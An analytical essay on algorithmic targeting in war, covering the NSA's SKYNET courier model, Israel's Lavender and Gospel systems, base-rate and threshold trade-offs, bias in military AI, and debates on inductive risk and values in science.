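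The analysts looked for people who travelled and used their phones like the couriers, and deliberately did not start from the couriers' own contacts and work outwards. A person could therefore score highly without ever having spoken to a suspect. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a page-by-page copy of the presentation, shows that the analysts used 80 features. One was the number of masts a phone had used, since the couriers travelled more than typical Pakistani phone users. A companion presentation among The Intercept's *SKYNET* documents lists other signs, including frequently switching the phone off, shared travel companions and common contacts.

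The known cases numbered seven, each a phone number paired with a SIM identity. To test the method, the analysts held back one pair, trained on the other six, checked how highly the missing one scored, and repeated this for each pair in turn. They assumed that phones drawn at random were not targets. For every version they reported the false alarm rate, the share of those random phones that the model wrongly flagged, at the threshold where it missed half the couriers:

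| Method and training data | False alarms when half the couriers are missed | Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Distance from the centroid, all features | 20% | not given | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with extra phones from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

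The strong results in the last row are probably partly real. The model put 21 phones already under surveillance in its top 500, where chance would put fewer than one. But the row is much weaker evidence about couriers than its precise figures would normally be. The test had only seven couriers, so missing one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. The false alarm rates come from a test on 100,000 random phones, so 0.008 percent means eight phones, and the same rate across all 55 million would mean about 4,400 false alarms.

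The extra training phones are a problem too. The analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", took the mobile numbers and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. They then trained the model to find couriers, largely by how they travel. This filter drops any courier who travels like everybody else, so the examples tend to resemble one another more than real couriers do. With the extra data, the model also did worse on one of the agency's own measures. The mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the held-back couriers come nearer the top, fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. With so few couriers, a change in either direction could be luck.

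The choice of comparison group also affected the measured accuracy. An early version of the centroid method had reached an equal error rate, the point where misses and false alarms are equally common, of 10 to 20 percent. It did much worse when the analysts compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region, because a local trader is harder to tell from a local courier than a foreign traveller is.

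Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that the statistician Patrick Ball called the methods "ridiculously optimistic", because a flaw in the training made the results unsound. The slides support him in showing that the NSA had little data to learn from, although it did keep each test courier out of the training data. The slides do not support the title's claim about deaths, because they describe an experiment in finding phones to watch and do not connect any SKYNET score to a strike.

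Outsiders can examine one match in the presentation. Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the phone with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and as an Al Jazeera employee. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and his work required him to travel and contact militants. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) objected that the agency had treated ordinary newsgathering as evidence of terrorism.

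The Intercept found that Zaidan already had a number in an American database of people suspected of links to terrorism, so the accusation apparently came before the score. The NSA declined to explain the basis for the accusation, and the slides contain no evidence for it. Papers from bin Laden's house tend to support Zaidan. In them, bin Laden discusses him as a journalist who was planning a documentary, wants him kept from interviewing the family, and worries that somebody might hide a tracking chip in his belongings.

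If Zaidan's denial is true, the analysts were presenting an error as a success. The model may have been right that he moved like a courier, and a file listing him as a member seemed to confirm the match. Counting phones already under surveillance has the same weakness, because it measures agreement with earlier suspicion. The other 479 phones in the top 500 might have belonged to unknown couriers or to people who travelled between cities for ordinary business.

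Phone data can still be useful. The CIA found bin Laden's hiding place partly by analysing a courier's calling patterns. But tracking one man whom investigators already suspect is much easier than picking him out from data on 55 million phones.

### Lavender and the Gospel

As far as the slides show, SKYNET was an experiment. Six Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call that a similar method was in daily use during the war in Gaza, which began after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. The system, named Lavender, analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated almost every one from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, the officers said, it had marked 37,000 people, about one resident in sixty, as suspected militants, most of them junior.

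They describe the method set out above, using known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as the examples. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, "Colonel Yoav", described a machine of this type that the army had first used in May 2021. He said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the decisions.

The army had changed its definition of a target before the software was involved. In earlier wars, the term "human target" referred to a senior commander whom the army could kill at home with civilians around. Officers built each case by hand, and the list held a few dozen names. After 7 October, the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank. It had not routinely tracked junior members, so it needed another way to find tens of thousands of them.

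The definition of a member then kept changing. An officer the article calls B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", under constant pressure to produce more. He said the number of people marked changed all the time because "it depends on where you set the bar of what ...". At times the army used a broader definition, and the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team had used "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training examples. Changing the examples is harder to notice than lowering the threshold, because it can give a civil defence worker a high rating while the threshold stays the same.

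The reported error rate comes from a single check. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff examined a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that Lavender was 90 percent accurate in identifying affiliation with Hamas. The army then approved its general use. If that accuracy had held for the whole list at its peak, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake.

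The real error rate could have been higher. Affiliation with Hamas is a broader category than membership of its military wing, so a clerk in one of its ministries might have been counted as a correct selection. The sample also came from one moment, and each later cut in the threshold would normally increase the share of errors. It isn't known what evidence the staff used to decide that a selection was correct. If they used the same phone records and files as the model, the 90 percent partly measures how often the staff and the model agreed.

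According to the officers, the people Lavender wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people with the same name and nickname as a member, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a member. B. said that most mistakes happened when a member gave his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed the new user's house.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds per target on the review that was supposed to catch such errors. He mainly checked that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. If he heard a woman's voice, the machine had probably made a mistake. This check can catch a phone that a militant has given to his wife, but not one he has given to his brother. Other officers treated the review as a formality, and one called the human role a "rubber stamp".

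Other software linked people to places, including a program called "Where's Daddy?" that alerted officers when a marked person entered the family home. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths per strike on a junior member. A mistake about who held a phone could therefore lead the army to bomb the wrong family's home.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, marks buildings. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation from earlier in the war, reports that the system recommended, among other things, attacks on homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad lived. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in 2021 the machine produced 100 in a day. A source from the unit that prepared the targets said, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage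 to generate". Less is known about the Gospel's scoring than about Lavender's. RUSI, a British defence research institute, noted that the army had not described how the Gospel creates a target.

### What the Israeli military says, and what outsiders can establish

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports that the military describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The military also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. It told +972 Magazine that such tools only assist officers, that an analyst must independently verify every target, and that officers assess each attack individually. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the military rejected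 outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, finds these accounts at least partly consistent. Both sides describe software that brings together information about people, but they disagree about how it was then used. A database with a rating beside each name becomes a target list once officers are ordered to treat a high rating as sufficient reason to target someone. Somebody who examined only the software could not tell whether such an order existed. The military's description of Lavender and the officers' account of how their units used it could therefore both be accurate.

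The military's denial that any system identifies operatives is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. In his 2023 lecture, which +972 Magazine describes as private, Colonel Yoav said his unit's machine found "dangerous people" by their similarity to people on lists of known militants, and had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads. He did not name Lavender, and the military may define "identify" so that only an analyst can do it. But his lecture and slides are better evidence that such a machine existed than anonymous testimony is, because they came from inside the army before the war, when no one had reason to be defensive.

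The evidence for how the army used Lavender is the testimony of the six officers. They had first-hand experience and agree on a good deal, but they are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) could not verify what they said. Their accounts also do not fully match. According to the investigation, the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, yet one officer said that the mass bombing of junior members took place only in the first week or two. Another remembered tens of thousands of names entering the tracking software some weeks later, when ground troops moved in. People in different units may have seen different things. Still, these discrepancies mean that nobody outside the army can say how many of the 37,000 it attacked, let alone how many of the dead it had misidentified. The features, the training data, the threshold on any given day and the results of the sample remain secret.

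Human Rights Watch (2024) assessed four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza and regards Lavender's ratings as problematic and risky. That judgement does not depend on the disputed numbers, because the weakness is in inferring that people belong to an armed group from their resemblance to known members, an inference the army's own officers described.

### Would perfect scores justify the attacks?

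Nearly all the criticism so far concerns people whom a system marks by mistake. But some critics of algorithmic warfare argue that individual scores can make mass attack look justified even if the system makes no errors.

A campaign's misidentification rate does not measure how many civilians it kills. Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. Suppose Lavender named all of them and nobody else, and the army attacked 10,000 of them at home. If each strike also killed four relatives or neighbours on average, 40,000 civilians would die, and the misidentification rate would still be zero.

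A score can at most establish whether someone belongs to the group. The law also requires the attacker to judge, for each attack, whether killing him is worth four other lives. Sarah Harrison, a former US Defense Department lawyer quoted by Arab News, objected to the reported limits for that reason: "You can't just set a tolerable number for a category of targets". She thought fifteen civilian deaths might occasionally be proportionate but at other times definitely would not be.

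The argument also includes the claim that scores persuade people to see the whole campaign as a series of justified single attacks, which is harder to establish. Some testimony is consistent with it. B. told +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly", he said, and that made it easier. A list with a reason beside each address also lets someone defend every attack individually while acknowledging the scale of the campaign, and official statements take this form. In +972 Magazine's earlier investigation, the air force's chief of staff is reported as saying that every attack had a legitimate military target, and also that the air force had struck whole neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner".

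But the same investigation contains evidence that the army could do this without scores. Sources describe "power targets", mostly high-rises and public buildings, which the army bombed to put pressure on Hamas through the population. One who had worked on earlier offensives said staff looked for towers where they could attribute half a floor to Hamas, and that the floor was "an excuse". The army needed only a nominal military reason for each building, and a person could supply it. The army first publicly defined power targets in 2014, five years before it set up its AI-based targeting centre.

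If Lavender's ratings reassured anyone, it must have been mostly people on the inside, such as officers and perhaps lawyers, because the army denied that a kill list existed instead of advertising the ratings to the public. The Gospel is a better example of public reassurance, because in November 2023 the army publicly credited it with targets that allowed great damage to the enemy and minimal damage to non-combatants.

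A simpler explanation for much of the destruction is that the new systems kept the air force supplied with targets. Intelligence sources recalled that in 2014 and 2021 it had run out of targets of military value within weeks. In a report carried by NZ Herald and based on more than a dozen interviews, some people familiar with the army's practices argued that automation had made it possible to accept more civilian deaths, because it could quickly produce so many targets, including low-level militants. But anger after 7 October might have raised the limits on civilian deaths anyway, and several of the officers spoke of revenge.

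B.'s account suggests that the most important decision was how many civilian deaths commanders would accept. He said that after the first week the army cut the limit from 15 to five per junior target. This made strikes really difficult, because officers could not bomb a house with the whole family at home. Then the army raised the limit again. As he describes it, the lower limit restrained attacks whatever rating Lavender gave the target.

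To test the claim about persuasion fairly, researchers could show officers or military lawyers the same proposed strike with a numerical rating, an analyst's written case or only a map reference, and compare how often they approve it with each. Until someone does this, the evidence supports a narrower claim, that scores gave the army more individual names for its campaign than its analysts could have supplied by hand. The evidence that scores also made officers more willing to approve strikes is mainly what B. said about himself.

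## Which value judgements does a target profile contain?

A limit on how many civilians a strike may kill is plainly a judgement about what lives are worth. A target profile contains similar judgements that look more like engineering decisions: who counts as a positive example, which people the data cover well, which features the model may use, what it is rewarded for in training and where to set the threshold. The threshold is the easiest of these to put into numbers.

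### What a threshold trades

In a hypothetical region of 1,000,000 people, 2 percent, or 20,000, belong to an armed group. A model gives every resident a score. With a loose threshold, it finds 90 percent of the members and wrongly flags 1 percent of non-members. With a strict threshold, it finds 60 percent and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of non-members.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold | Added by moving from strict to loose |
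|---|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 12,000 | 18,000 | 6,000 |
| Non-members flagged | 980 | 9,800 | 8,820 |
| Share of flagged people who are not members | 7.6% | 35% | 60% of the added names |
| Overall accuracy | 99.1% | 98.8% | |

With the loose threshold, the model is 98.8 percent accurate, yet about 35 percent of the people it flags are not members. Accuracy is high mostly because it counts the 970,200 non-members whom the model correctly did not flag. A program that flagged nobody would be 98 percent accurate.

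*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calls this problem the base-rate trap. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of members the model finds and *q* the share of others it wrongly flags, then the share of flagged people who are not members is:

*q(1 − b) / [sb + q(1 − b)]*

When members are rare, *1 − b* is so much larger than *b* that even a tiny *q* produces many wrong names. If 18,000 of the 20,000 members leave the region, the loose threshold will catch 1,800 of those who remain and the same 9,800 non-members, so 84 percent of the names will be wrong. If a military uses such a list successfully, members will become rarer and the list will become less reliable, unless somebody keeps adjusting the threshold.

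Moving from the strict threshold to the loose one adds 6,000 members and 8,820 other people, or nearly three non-members for every two members. The loose list as a whole has almost two members for each non-member, because it also includes the easy cases that the strict threshold had already found. A commander who sees only the overall figure won't learn that most of the added people are non-members.

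If every flag leads to an attack, the loose threshold leads to attacks on 6,000 more members, but also to 8,820 more attacks on the wrong people. The strict threshold leaves those 6,000 members free to fight, and some of them will kill people too. Choosing a threshold therefore means deciding how many lives a military gain justifies, and further testing cannot show which answer is right. *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019) describes an argument in which Kraemer and colleagues reach the same conclusion about medical imaging. Software that looks for infected cells can be designed to miss fewer sick patients or to send fewer healthy ones to surgery, and two designers with different values can rationally choose differently.

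### Putting a price on each error

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived a rule for setting the threshold once somebody has put a cost on each outcome. The costs don't have to be in money. In the simplest case, correct results cost nothing, *C_FP* is the cost of a false positive and *C_FN* the cost of a false negative. If a person has a probability *p* of being a member, flagging him has an expected cost of *(1 − p) × C_FP*, and leaving him alone has an expected cost of *p × C_FN*. Flagging is the cheaper option when:

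*p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)*

If wrongly flagging someone is nine times as bad as missing a member, the threshold is 0.9, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.99. Anyone who knows the threshold can also work out how much worse one error would have to be than the other to justify it. A threshold of 0.2 makes sense only if missing a member is four times as bad as wrongly flagging someone.

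In the invented region, 14,820 people score between the two thresholds, and about 40 percent of them are members. Adding them all to the list reduces the total harm from errors only if a false positive is less than 0.68 times as bad as a false negative. So a government that thinks mistakenly attacking a civilian is at least as bad as letting a fighter go cannot consistently use the loose list for attacks. It could still use the list to decide whom to investigate, because wrongly investigating someone does far less harm.

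The simple rule counts only the harm done by errors. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) points out that a threshold depends on how good or bad all four possible outcomes are, including the two correct ones. In targeting, even a strike on a real member does harm if it kills bystanders. Let *B* be the expected harm to bystanders, which is the same whether or not the target is a member. The threshold then becomes *(C_FP + B) / (C_FP + C_FN)*. Once *B* is as large as *C_FN*, the threshold reaches 1, and no score is high enough to justify the attack. Elkan proves more generally that if acting correctly is at least as bad as failing to act, the best policy is never to act.

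The consequences of an error also vary from case to case. Elkan gives the example of a bank that loses the full amount of any fraudulent purchase it approves, and so should be more suspicious of large purchases than of small ones. Similarly, missing an armed group's bomb-maker is far more serious than missing its cook, but a single threshold for "member" applies equally to both.

The rule also needs accurate probabilities, which many models don't supply. Elkan notes that one common type of model tends to give scores much too close to 0 or 1, even when it ranks cases in the right order. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, engineers can use the cost ratio from his rule directly only if the model's probabilities are accurate and the data are representative.

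A wrong base rate alone can make a model's probabilities badly wrong. Because members are rare, engineers may train a model on equal numbers of members and non-members. Elkan gives a formula for correcting the scores when the real proportion is different. In a region where 2 percent of people are members, a score of 0.9 from such a model corresponds to a probability of about 16 percent. A commander who read the 0.9 as a probability would believe that nine in ten people with that score were members, when about five in six were not.

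The rule also doesn't determine who should decide how much weight each kind of error gets. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) raises this question about software that predicts reoffending, and notes that officials sometimes adjust such models to local preferences and stakeholders' values. People living in territory that an enemy is bombing suffer most of the harm from false positives and have no comparable say.

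### Choices that come before the threshold

Changing the definition of a positive example can change the apparent error rate without changing the names on the list. Suppose 4,900 of the 9,800 people wrongly flagged in the invented region are teachers and clerks who work for the armed group. Redefining "member" to include the group's employees would reduce the share of wrong names from 35 to 18 percent, even though nobody had learned anything new about these people. Under the new definition, the model would also have missed many other teachers and clerks, but staff who checked only a sample of the list would not notice. This could happen in practice, since the training examples for Lavender reportedly included ministry employees.

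The data may also cover some groups of people much better than others. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, examines the bias that can result, which it defines as an unintended inclination towards or against certain people that is systemic and unfair. A biased system may mistake a civilian for a target. It may also fail to detect civilians who are there, so that commanders underestimate how many people an attack will hurt.

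The report's examples cover several kinds of people:

- **Gender and age.** A model that has learned to associate the enemy with groups of young men carrying weapons may mark hunters, or men firing into the air at a celebration. If designers treat the male body as standard, they may misjudge what a weapon does to other people, such as children and pregnant women.
- **Ethnicity.** If the available pictures of terrorists mostly show dark-skinned people, a model trained on them may be quicker to mark black people as threats. A system with incomplete training data may also recognise light-skinned civilians more often than dark-skinned ones.
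- **Disability.** A system may interpret shouting, or a failure to respond, as hostile when the cause is a psychosocial, intellectual or sensory impairment. It may not detect wheelchair users at all if they were missing from its training images. The share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 percent in peacetime to as much as 30 percent during a conflict, so data from before a war may badly undercount them.
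- **Poverty.** Software that uses phone activity to estimate how many civilians are in an area will miss people without phones.

SIPRI's researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed five experts and discussed hypothetical cases with 15 experts at a workshop in Stockholm in February 2025. Their report therefore shows how bias could cause harm, but does not measure how often any system in use makes these mistakes. It also excludes cases where a system trained on male fighters fails to recognise female ones, on the grounds that these pose no humanitarian risk. This limit is reasonable for a study of harm to civilians from attacks, but a fighter the system misses may go on to kill civilians.

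Average figures can hide this kind of bias. Bruun and Bo, who summarised the findings for an ICRC blog, give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy in a place where migrant workers commonly use them. Suppose the invented region has 50,000 innocent migrant workers and the model wrongly flags 5 percent of them, or 2,500 people. If it also wrongly flags 7,300 of the other 930,000 non-members, the overall rate is still 1 percent, but an innocent migrant worker is more than six times as likely as another innocent resident to be wrongly flagged.

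Deciding whether that difference is unfair takes a further judgement. *Fairness in machine learning* argues against using equal false positive rates as the measure of fairness, and an army might reply that prepaid cards really are more common among the group's members. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), an earlier SIPRI paper, describes two senses of the word "bias". In the neutral sense, a self-driving car trained in London is biased towards London, which is not a problem if it only drives there. Any target profile is biased in this sense, since its purpose is to single some things out. In the other sense, bias is a tendency to treat some groups unfairly, and deciding what is unfair requires moral argument as well as statistics.

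The remedies also involve value judgements. SIPRI recommends data that represent the people who live where the system will operate, including local minorities, families and dialects. Getting such data may require much closer surveillance of those people, so an army might have to intrude on a whole population's privacy to make fewer mistakes about some of its members.

Somebody also has to decide which features the model may use. If an armed group has no female fighters, letting the model use sex as a feature will spare many women and probably improve the test results, but every man will get a higher score for being a man. Leaving sex out may not help much, because a person's job, travel and phone calls can reveal it. SIPRI warns that a model may find such correlations without its designers intending it.

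Leaving a feature out can also lead to deaths. At the SIPRI workshop, participants discussed an imaginary loitering munition that would hold its fire if it detected somebody with both arms raised above the head. Several objected that people surrender differently in different cultures. The designers' choice of gesture would therefore determine who could surrender to the weapon.

The training objective also contains a value judgement, even if the engineers use the standard settings. Elkan explains that standard learning methods aim to maximise accuracy, which amounts to using a threshold of 0.5. Under his rule, that threshold is right only if the two errors are equally bad. An engineer who uses these methods without considering whether killing a civilian is worse than missing a fighter will therefore build a system that weights the two errors equally.

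When one category is rare, the standard reward can produce a useless program. Elkan reports that in such cases a well-known program for building decision trees often reduces the whole tree to a single answer, the common category. For the invented region, that would be the program that flags nobody and is 98 percent accurate. Engineers can avoid this by giving some examples more weight during training. To make a standard learner behave as if its threshold were 0.9, Elkan's formula gives each non-member nine times the usual weight. The judgement that a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative then appears in the training code as a sampling weight of 9, which a later reader could easily mistake for a technical adjustment.

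### Does accepting a claim require a value judgement?

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can leave moral choices to the people who use their results, and an engineer who accepts the points above might still say that engineers can. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, claimed that scientists can't, even in pure science. They accept or reject hypotheses, and since no evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical judgement.

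Rudner points out that people would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some poison, but would need much less certainty to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wonders how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists required that exploding the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously framed the question that way.

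The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". On this view, an analyst who writes "this man is a member" is judging that the evidence is good enough to say so, as well as reporting it. Whether it is good enough depends on what will happen to the man if she is wrong.

The same applies to an army that approves a system because it scored 90 percent in a test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) extends the arguments of Rudner and his successors to machine learning, with the example of a research challenge to predict how people's lives would turn out. If the scores lead researchers to overestimate how predictable lives are, governments may adopt policies that harm the people they are meant to help, while an underestimate may lead governments to pass up policies that would have worked. Researchers should therefore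 decide how much evidence to demand for either conclusion by considering the harm each mistake would do.

### Could the system just report a probability?

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner that if accepting a hypothesis involves value judgements, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and report only how probable they are. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. The probability that it is safe might be high enough for a vet to inoculate pet monkeys but too low for a doctor to inoculate children. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe cannot serve both, but one who reports the probability lets each weigh it against what is at stake.

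DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), three American air force officers, propose a military version of this arrangement in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*. They divide a decision into four steps: listing the options, listing their possible results, estimating how likely each result is, and deciding how much each result matters. They would leave the first three steps mostly to machines, because people are poor at estimating probabilities, and the last to commanders.

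The proposal has advantages over a system that outputs only "target" or "not target". The commander can use different thresholds for different purposes, as the vet and the doctor do. A score of 0.6 may be high enough to justify watching a house for longer but far too low to justify bombing it. She can also take account of bystanders, or of what else she knows about the man. Jeffrey remarks that somebody who tries the ice on a lake can't arrange to fall in only partway. A strike is just as final, but the commander can watch the house for another day instead, and a score helps her see when that might be enough.

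A commander may see a name and "member, 0.87" on a screen, but she can't look at all million scores in the invented region. Somebody has to decide which ones reach her, perhaps by showing only the highest few thousand or only those above some minimum. This is another threshold, set before she sees anything, and it determines which members she never considers and which innocent people are shown to her as likely members.

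The score also depends on judgements that the commander can't undo. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) makes this point against Jeffrey with a case from toxicology. In 1978, scientists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats given dioxin. Pathologists have since re-examined the slides of the rats' livers at least twice and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990, seven pathologists reviewed the slides at the paper industry's request. They couldn't agree on how to classify some of the slides, so they decided by majority vote. The new count made dioxin look less dangerous, and Maine relaxed its regulations.

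A pathologist who counts every borderline slide as cancer makes the chemical look more dangerous, which may cost industry money needlessly, while one who counts none of them makes it look safer, which may harm the public. Regulators who receive only the final numbers cannot correct for either habit, because they don't know which slides were doubtful. Douglas concludes that scientists take such risks at every stage of their work, including when they choose a method and describe the data, and that they ought to consider the consequences.

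People who label examples for a targeting system may have to decide whether a man who twice carried a message for an armed group is a member. If they say yes in every doubtful case to avoid missing a member, men like him will get higher scores. A commander can raise the required score from 0.87 to 0.95, but she still won't know how much of a man's score comes from the annotators' caution.

Hiding the stakes from annotators would only partly help. Douglas considers whether pathologists could examine slides without knowing which rats had received dioxin, so that any tendency to see too many or too few tumours might affect dosed and undosed rats equally and cancel out. But other liver damage revealed which rats had received higher doses, and most of the borderline slides came from those rats. Doubtful cases of group membership are probably concentrated too, among fighters' relatives and residents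 of towns the group governs, so a tendency to answer "yes" would mostly affect those people.

Rudner had also anticipated the reply that scientists could just report probabilities. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.87 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.87. Jeffrey thought this was one of the most serious difficulties for his own view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it, but he denied that they could save Rudner's. The dispute is hard to settle for science in general, but Rudner's point has practical consequences for a targeting system. Somebody has to decide whether the model's probabilities are accurate enough to show to a commander, and how much testing is enough depends on what she will do with them.

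Jeffrey's argument is also strongest when a scientist cannot know how people will use a result. A law of physics, for example, matters to many decisions with different stakes. He allows that industrial quality control is different, because the context usually makes clear which actions are being considered. Targeting software is much more like quality control than physics. Its builders know what a high score is for, so they can hardly claim that the consequences of a mistake are too varied to consider.

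Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for people who advise governments. They have to put their results into a form that policymakers can use, and she argues that they can't do this without making value judgements. A designer who decides whether a screen shows "0.87", "high confidence" or a red box around a man's face is in a similar position.

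How commanders respond to such displays is partly an empirical question. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that the way a system presents its recommendations can make people more likely to accept them uncritically, even when the decision is entirely theirs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) gives some reason for optimism about trained officers. The researchers asked members of the public and cadets at West Point, the American military academy, to identify targets in an imaginary scenario, with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. They conclude that training appears to make cadets more likely to use the advice appropriately, though they say their experiment cannot prove it. Better training could help commanders give a score the right amount of weight, but they would not learn from it how an annotator had handled the doubtful cases behind the score.

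Jeffrey's advice is still worth following, because a probability gives the commander more information than a yes or no. But the advice leaves her only the last value judgement to make, and she may believe she is making all of them.

### Are written values easier to inspect?

Supporters of military AI can reply that human analysts make the same judgements without writing them down. If these judgements are unavoidable, it may be better to have them in software, where other people can find them.

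Rudner would have had some sympathy with this. He thought that scientists who unconsciously made value decisions left part of their method "scientifically out of control", and that objectivity required them to be precise about which value judgements they were making. DeWees and colleagues want commanders to state their trade-offs in numbers. In their example, a commander assigns 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and minus 500 to losing a fighter jet. She should be indifferent between sinking one carrier without losing a jet and sinking two carriers but losing two jets. If she isn't, the numbers don't express what she values, and she should change them.

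A reviewer can check a model in ways that are hard to apply to an analyst's unwritten judgement. She can run the invented region's model with both thresholds, list the 14,820 people whom only one of them selects, and investigate a sample. If she knows who the real members are, she can compare the error rates for migrant workers and other residents. She can also change one item in a person's record, such as the type of phone card, and see how this affects the score. An analyst can't reliably say how he would have judged the same file with one detail changed, and if he looks at it again he will remember his first answer.

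The advantage is greatest for thresholds and costs, which somebody has to enter as numbers, and much smaller for labels and data coverage. A system can fail to recognise people in wheelchairs without any instruction in its code to ignore them, because nobody collected their pictures. A reviewer will find that gap only if she thinks to test for it. Annotators also judge doubtful cases in their heads, and the software stores only their answers. So the defence is right about the threshold, but the threshold is applied to scores that depend partly on judgements no easier to inspect than an analyst's opinion.

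A precise number can also be hard to interpret. Someone who reads "threshold: 0.6" in a configuration file can't tell from it how many innocent people the system will flag. A commander who approves the number may not realise that she has agreed to 8,820 more false positives. DeWees and colleagues' points are easier to understand, but in their worked example they give a value to a carrier and a jet and none to a bystander, although they say that commanders must weigh civilian lives as well. They also admit that the arrangement will fail if commanders are unwilling to face the ethical consequences of stating their trade-offs.

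Armies already make some value judgements explicit without software by writing them into orders, such as limits on civilian deaths per strike. Critics could attack the limits reported from Gaza partly because they were explicit, but being explicit did not make them low. Writing a judgement down makes it easier to challenge if someone with the power to change it is willing to listen.

Armies could at least make the labels easier to inspect by having several people label each case separately and recording where they disagree. In the same way, the split among the seven pathologists showed how uncertain the liver slides were. Engineers could then train the model twice, once with the doubtful cases labelled as members and once as non-members. If someone's score rose above the threshold in only one version, his place on the list would depend on how the doubtful cases were labelled, and a commander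 could know that before deciding what to do about him.

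## Can the legal categories of war be written as a profile?

An engineer can write a legal category as a profile if a definite fact determines what belongs to it and a sensor or record can show that fact at the moment of the strike. Some categories in the law of war come close to meeting both conditions, while others are far from meeting them.

### Objects

The easiest targets to write as a profile are objects that the law treats as military by nature, such as tanks, fighter jets, warships and military radars. Their status depends mostly on their type, which a sensor can often detect and which won't change between a weapon's launch and its strike. The ICRC adds that they are usually easy to tell from civilian objects. For example, a weapon that responds to the signature of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. An air-defence radar suits a profile especially well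 because the signal a weapon detects is also what makes the radar useful to the enemy.

Even for military equipment, the type of object does not always determine whether it may lawfully be attacked. Destroying a tank that its crew abandoned in a field a year ago may offer no military advantage, although its outline still matches the profile. The ICRC therefore accepts advance classification of such objects only "to some extent".

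Other objects become military through their location, use or purpose. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a hotel where troops are staying temporarily and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. A database can store the hill's coordinates, but they do not show whether the hill still matters to the battle. A commander who has picked out a particular hill does not need a profile. The hotel's status depends on whether soldiers are using it. A camera might show them at the entrance, but a profile of the building would still match after they had left. The bridge's status depends on what the enemy intends to do next, which analysts have to infer from troop movements, intercepted orders and any other information they have.

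Sharper sensors would not solve this, because military targets and civilian objects can look alike. The ICRC describes an autonomous weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Civilians fleeing the fighting may be driving similar trucks.

### People

Combatant status depends on membership of a party's armed forces. In a war between states, a uniform and an openly carried rifle are good evidence of membership, and a camera can detect both. But military medics and chaplains also wear uniforms, and the law protects them. Fighters in an armed group may wear no uniform, so analysts must rely on phone records and a disputed definition of "member".

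A profile of a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities would have to capture what he is doing, how it is connected with the conflict and when it stops. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He remains protected if he wants them for personal gain, but soldiers may attack him during the theft if he is stealing them to help the other side. Drone footage of the theft could look the same in both cases. An intercepted message about delivering the weapons might reveal his purpose, but an analyst who used it would be judging this particular man's conduct rather than matching him to a general pattern.

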